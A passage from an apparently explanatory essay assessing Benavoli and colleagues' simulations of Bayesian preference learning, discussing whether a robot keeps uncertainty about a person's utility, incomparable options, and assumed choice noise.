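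Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations. In each, they drew a utility function at random, generated 30 noisy preferences from it, and had the robot update on them using four methods. One produced a single best estimate, much as an ordinary neural network would. Two approximated the posterior with a normal distribution, fitted in different ways, and the fourth sampled from the posterior without that approximation. The robot with the single estimate never asked the person. The other three methods led to broadly similar decisions, and the sampling method came closest to the best ones. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that it is "better to be approximately Bayesian than to ignore uncertainty entirely".

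The simulations support keeping the uncertainty less strongly than they seem to, because they measure how often the robot chose each action, not how much utility the person received. Benavoli and colleagues' theorem already implied that a robot with a single estimate would never ask, so that result confirms the mathematics more than it tests the method. The case for keeping the uncertainty rests mainly on calculations like the one above. Benavoli and colleagues also offer the simulations as a reply to the objection that Bayesian updating is NP-hard. The simulations show that approximation can work with 30 preferences and a convenient prior, but the result that Davis cites still rules out an efficient method guaranteed to work on every problem.

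The model can also be wrong about people who judge options by more than one standard. Suppose one job scores 8 for interest and 2 for security, and another scores 3 and 6. If a woman weights the standards equally, she prefers the first job by 5 to 4.5. If she gives interest only 40% of the weight, she prefers the second by 4.8 to 4.4. If her weights vary from day to day and she has to choose, she will seem to make random errors, when in fact she can't compare the jobs. Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people say that they can't compare two options, and having the robot learn several utility functions at once. Systems that learn from forced choices between two answers, as many language models do, lose this information.

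The model also assumes that the robot knows how noisy the person's choices are. With σ = 1, one choice between options that differ by 1 has a likelihood ratio of about 3.2 : 1, and five independent choices for the same option give about 320 : 1. If σ is really 3, the five choices give only about 6.6 : 1. A robot could measure the noise in someone's present choices by offering her the same options again, but it couldn't measure how far those choices differ from the ones she would make after a thousand years of thought.
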